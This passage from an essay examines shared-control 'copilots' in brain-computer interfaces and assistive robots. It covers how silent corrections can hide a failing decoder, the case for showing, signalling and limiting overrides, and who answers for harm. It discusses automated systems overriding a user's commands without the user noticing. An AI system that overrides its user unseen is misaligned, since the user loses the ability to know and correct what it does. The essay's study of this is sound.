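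This design can still interrupt a user. The robot moved to the next step when his commands paused for 1.1 seconds, and badly chosen settings ended some steps before he had the knife or fork where he wanted it. He also could not do anything outside the script, such as scraping off the icing. The approach works best for routine tasks where designers know in advance which choices people care about.

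### Corrections that hide a failing decoder

Silent corrections can hide a decline in the decoder's accuracy. Suppose a copilot fixes three quarters of wrong commands and leaves correct ones alone. If the decoder's accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, its errors rise from 20 to 40 per 100 commands, but the movements that go wrong rise only from 5 to 10. The user may not notice the problem until they are somewhere unfamiliar, such as a friend's kitchen, where the copilot doesn't recognise the objects and can't correct much.

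Users could also stop improving. They learn to produce clearer signals by seeing what each attempt does, but the copilot's corrections make good and bad attempts produce the same movement.

Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup (2010) measured a related effect in *Biased feedback in brain-computer interfaces*. Eleven healthy people steered a falling ball into one of two baskets by imagining hand movements. In 80% of trials, the software secretly pushed the ball towards the correct or the wrong basket. Decoder accuracy averaged 67–68% regardless of the push. But people who were good at the task seemed to get worse when the software pushed the ball, while accuracy in the weakest sessions rose from 54% to 62% when it pushed strongly towards the correct basket.

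That split may be partly a statistical artifact. The researchers sorted sessions by accuracy in the undistorted trials, only 36 per session, and then measured improvement against those same trials. A session with unlucky undistorted trials would appear to improve under any distortion. Consistent with this, the weakest sessions also rose to 59% when the software pushed strongly towards the wrong basket. *Designing Guiding Systems for Brain-Computer Interfaces* draws on this experiment to recommend realistic feedback that points out experienced users' errors, which is sensible advice but has little evidence behind it.

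The experiment also had no copilot, and the distortion changed with every four-second trial, so it can't show how much skill a user would lose, or how much decoder drift would go unnoticed, over months of assistance. Glaw (2026) reviews the wider field in *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* and calls for long-term studies in real-world settings instead of short laboratory tasks.

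Designers can watch for drift by recording the raw commands alongside the final movements. Suppose a decoder made 20 errors per 100 commands when the user last calibrated it, and the copilot now overrides 35 per 100. Either the copilot is overruling at least 15 correct commands, or the decoder has got worse. A short test with known targets and the copilot switched off would show which. Milli and colleagues use a similar check to detect a faulty model of the person. One type of robot they analyse should nearly always obey a person's first order, so early disobedience suggests its model is missing something.

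The decoder shouldn't learn from the final movements. If the copilot wrongly changes "right" to "left" and the decoder treats "left" as what the user wanted, the decoder will learn to make the same mistake.

### Showing, signalling and limiting overrides

Showing the planned action lets the user stop a mistake before it happens. In the kitchen study, the selected action turned blue while it was pending. If the user clenched their jaw, it turned red and the robot carried out the alternative. This worked because there were only two options and the jaw signal was far more reliable than the EEG. With eight options, canceling one would still leave seven to choose from. Showing the action also makes every choice take longer, and the user has to keep watching. The self-feeding robot similarly announced aloud which movements the user could control at each step.

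The system could also signal each override as it happens, for example with a tone. At 35 overrides per 100 commands and one command per second, the user would hear a tone about every three seconds and soon learn to ignore it.

Collier and colleagues suggest a measure that could help select the important overrides. They calculated the angle between the user's command and the robot's movement, and found that larger angles went with a weaker sense of agency. But they used a joystick, which transmits commands accurately. If an EEG decoder misreads "left" as "right" and the copilot corrects it, the angle is 180 degrees even though the robot is doing what the user wanted. A better trigger for alerting the user might be several overrides of the same command in a row. Either the user means the command or the decoder has a persistent fault, and the user needs to know in both cases.

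A copilot shouldn't hide its overrides from someone who may need the device to obey in an emergency, even though signaling them may make people feel less in control. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment felt better about assistance they hadn't noticed. In their 2025 review, Farhadi and colleagues warn that frequent overrides without clear justification can frustrate users and erode trust. They also argue that users need to anticipate a system's actions to supervise it.

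Users can also limit the assistance themselves. Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial that set the robot's share of control. Participants didn't touch the dial during the task in two thirds of 192 trials, and the average setting was close to the initial 50% in just over half. The default setting therefore matters a lot. Someone with paralysis might also have to turn the dial through the same unreliable decoder.

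Agreeing on limits in advance would be more practical. A user could allow the wheelchair to push light furniture, or allow the arm to carry hot drinks when nobody else is within reach. These limits would cover the chair and the tea, but not the hidden pill bottle. In that case, the copilot could give way when the user keeps repeating an overruled command, but move slowly and keep a risk filter active. A slipped electrode can also produce the same command repeatedly, so the user would need a separate way to stop the arm.

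### Who answers for harm

Suppose the user sends a command, the copilot changes it, and the arm spills hot tea on a visitor. Legal liability depends on the country and the circumstances. For moral responsibility, it helps to ask whether the spill would have happened without the override, and whether it would have happened without the command.

If the user commanded "left" and the copilot swung the arm right into the visitor, the override caused the harm, and its designers should answer for it. If the decoder decoded "left" as "right" and the copilot let the command through, the user is still not at fault, because the manufacturer connected a decoder with a known error rate to an arm that can scald someone. If the user deliberately confirmed a risky movement and the arm carried it out correctly, the user bears more of the responsibility, provided they understood the risk and could have stopped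 the movement.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when neither the user's action nor the copilot's would have caused harm alone. For example, the user moves a cup towards a visitor, expecting to stop in time, but the copilot smooths the movement and the arm stops later than the user expected. The manufacturer could have tested thousands of such combinations and the user couldn't, which is a good reason for the manufacturer to bear the larger share of responsibility.

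*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of clinical robots, recommends that reports on these systems state who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. The same list would suit reports on copilots used at home. Farhadi and colleagues want the human to lead partly to preserve accountability, but users aren't responsible for movements they could not prevent, even if they are called the leader.

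Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026) found in three experiments that more assistance reduced users' sense of agency, however difficult the task was. They warn that this can make users feel less responsible for the consequences.

A user could also make the opposite error and sincerely take the blame for a spill that the copilot caused. In Wen and colleagues' study, 16 of the 17 students didn't notice that the computer was ignoring many of their commands, and in Evans and colleagues' study, some participants felt in control of a cursor that moved at random.

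Investigators would need a timestamped log of the decoder's output and confidence, the copilot's goal probabilities, and the movement the copilot sent to the arm. Even a complete log wouldn't include what the user meant. The closest record of that is a confirmation the user gives through a separate, more reliable signal, such as a jaw clench, before the arm tilts the cup.
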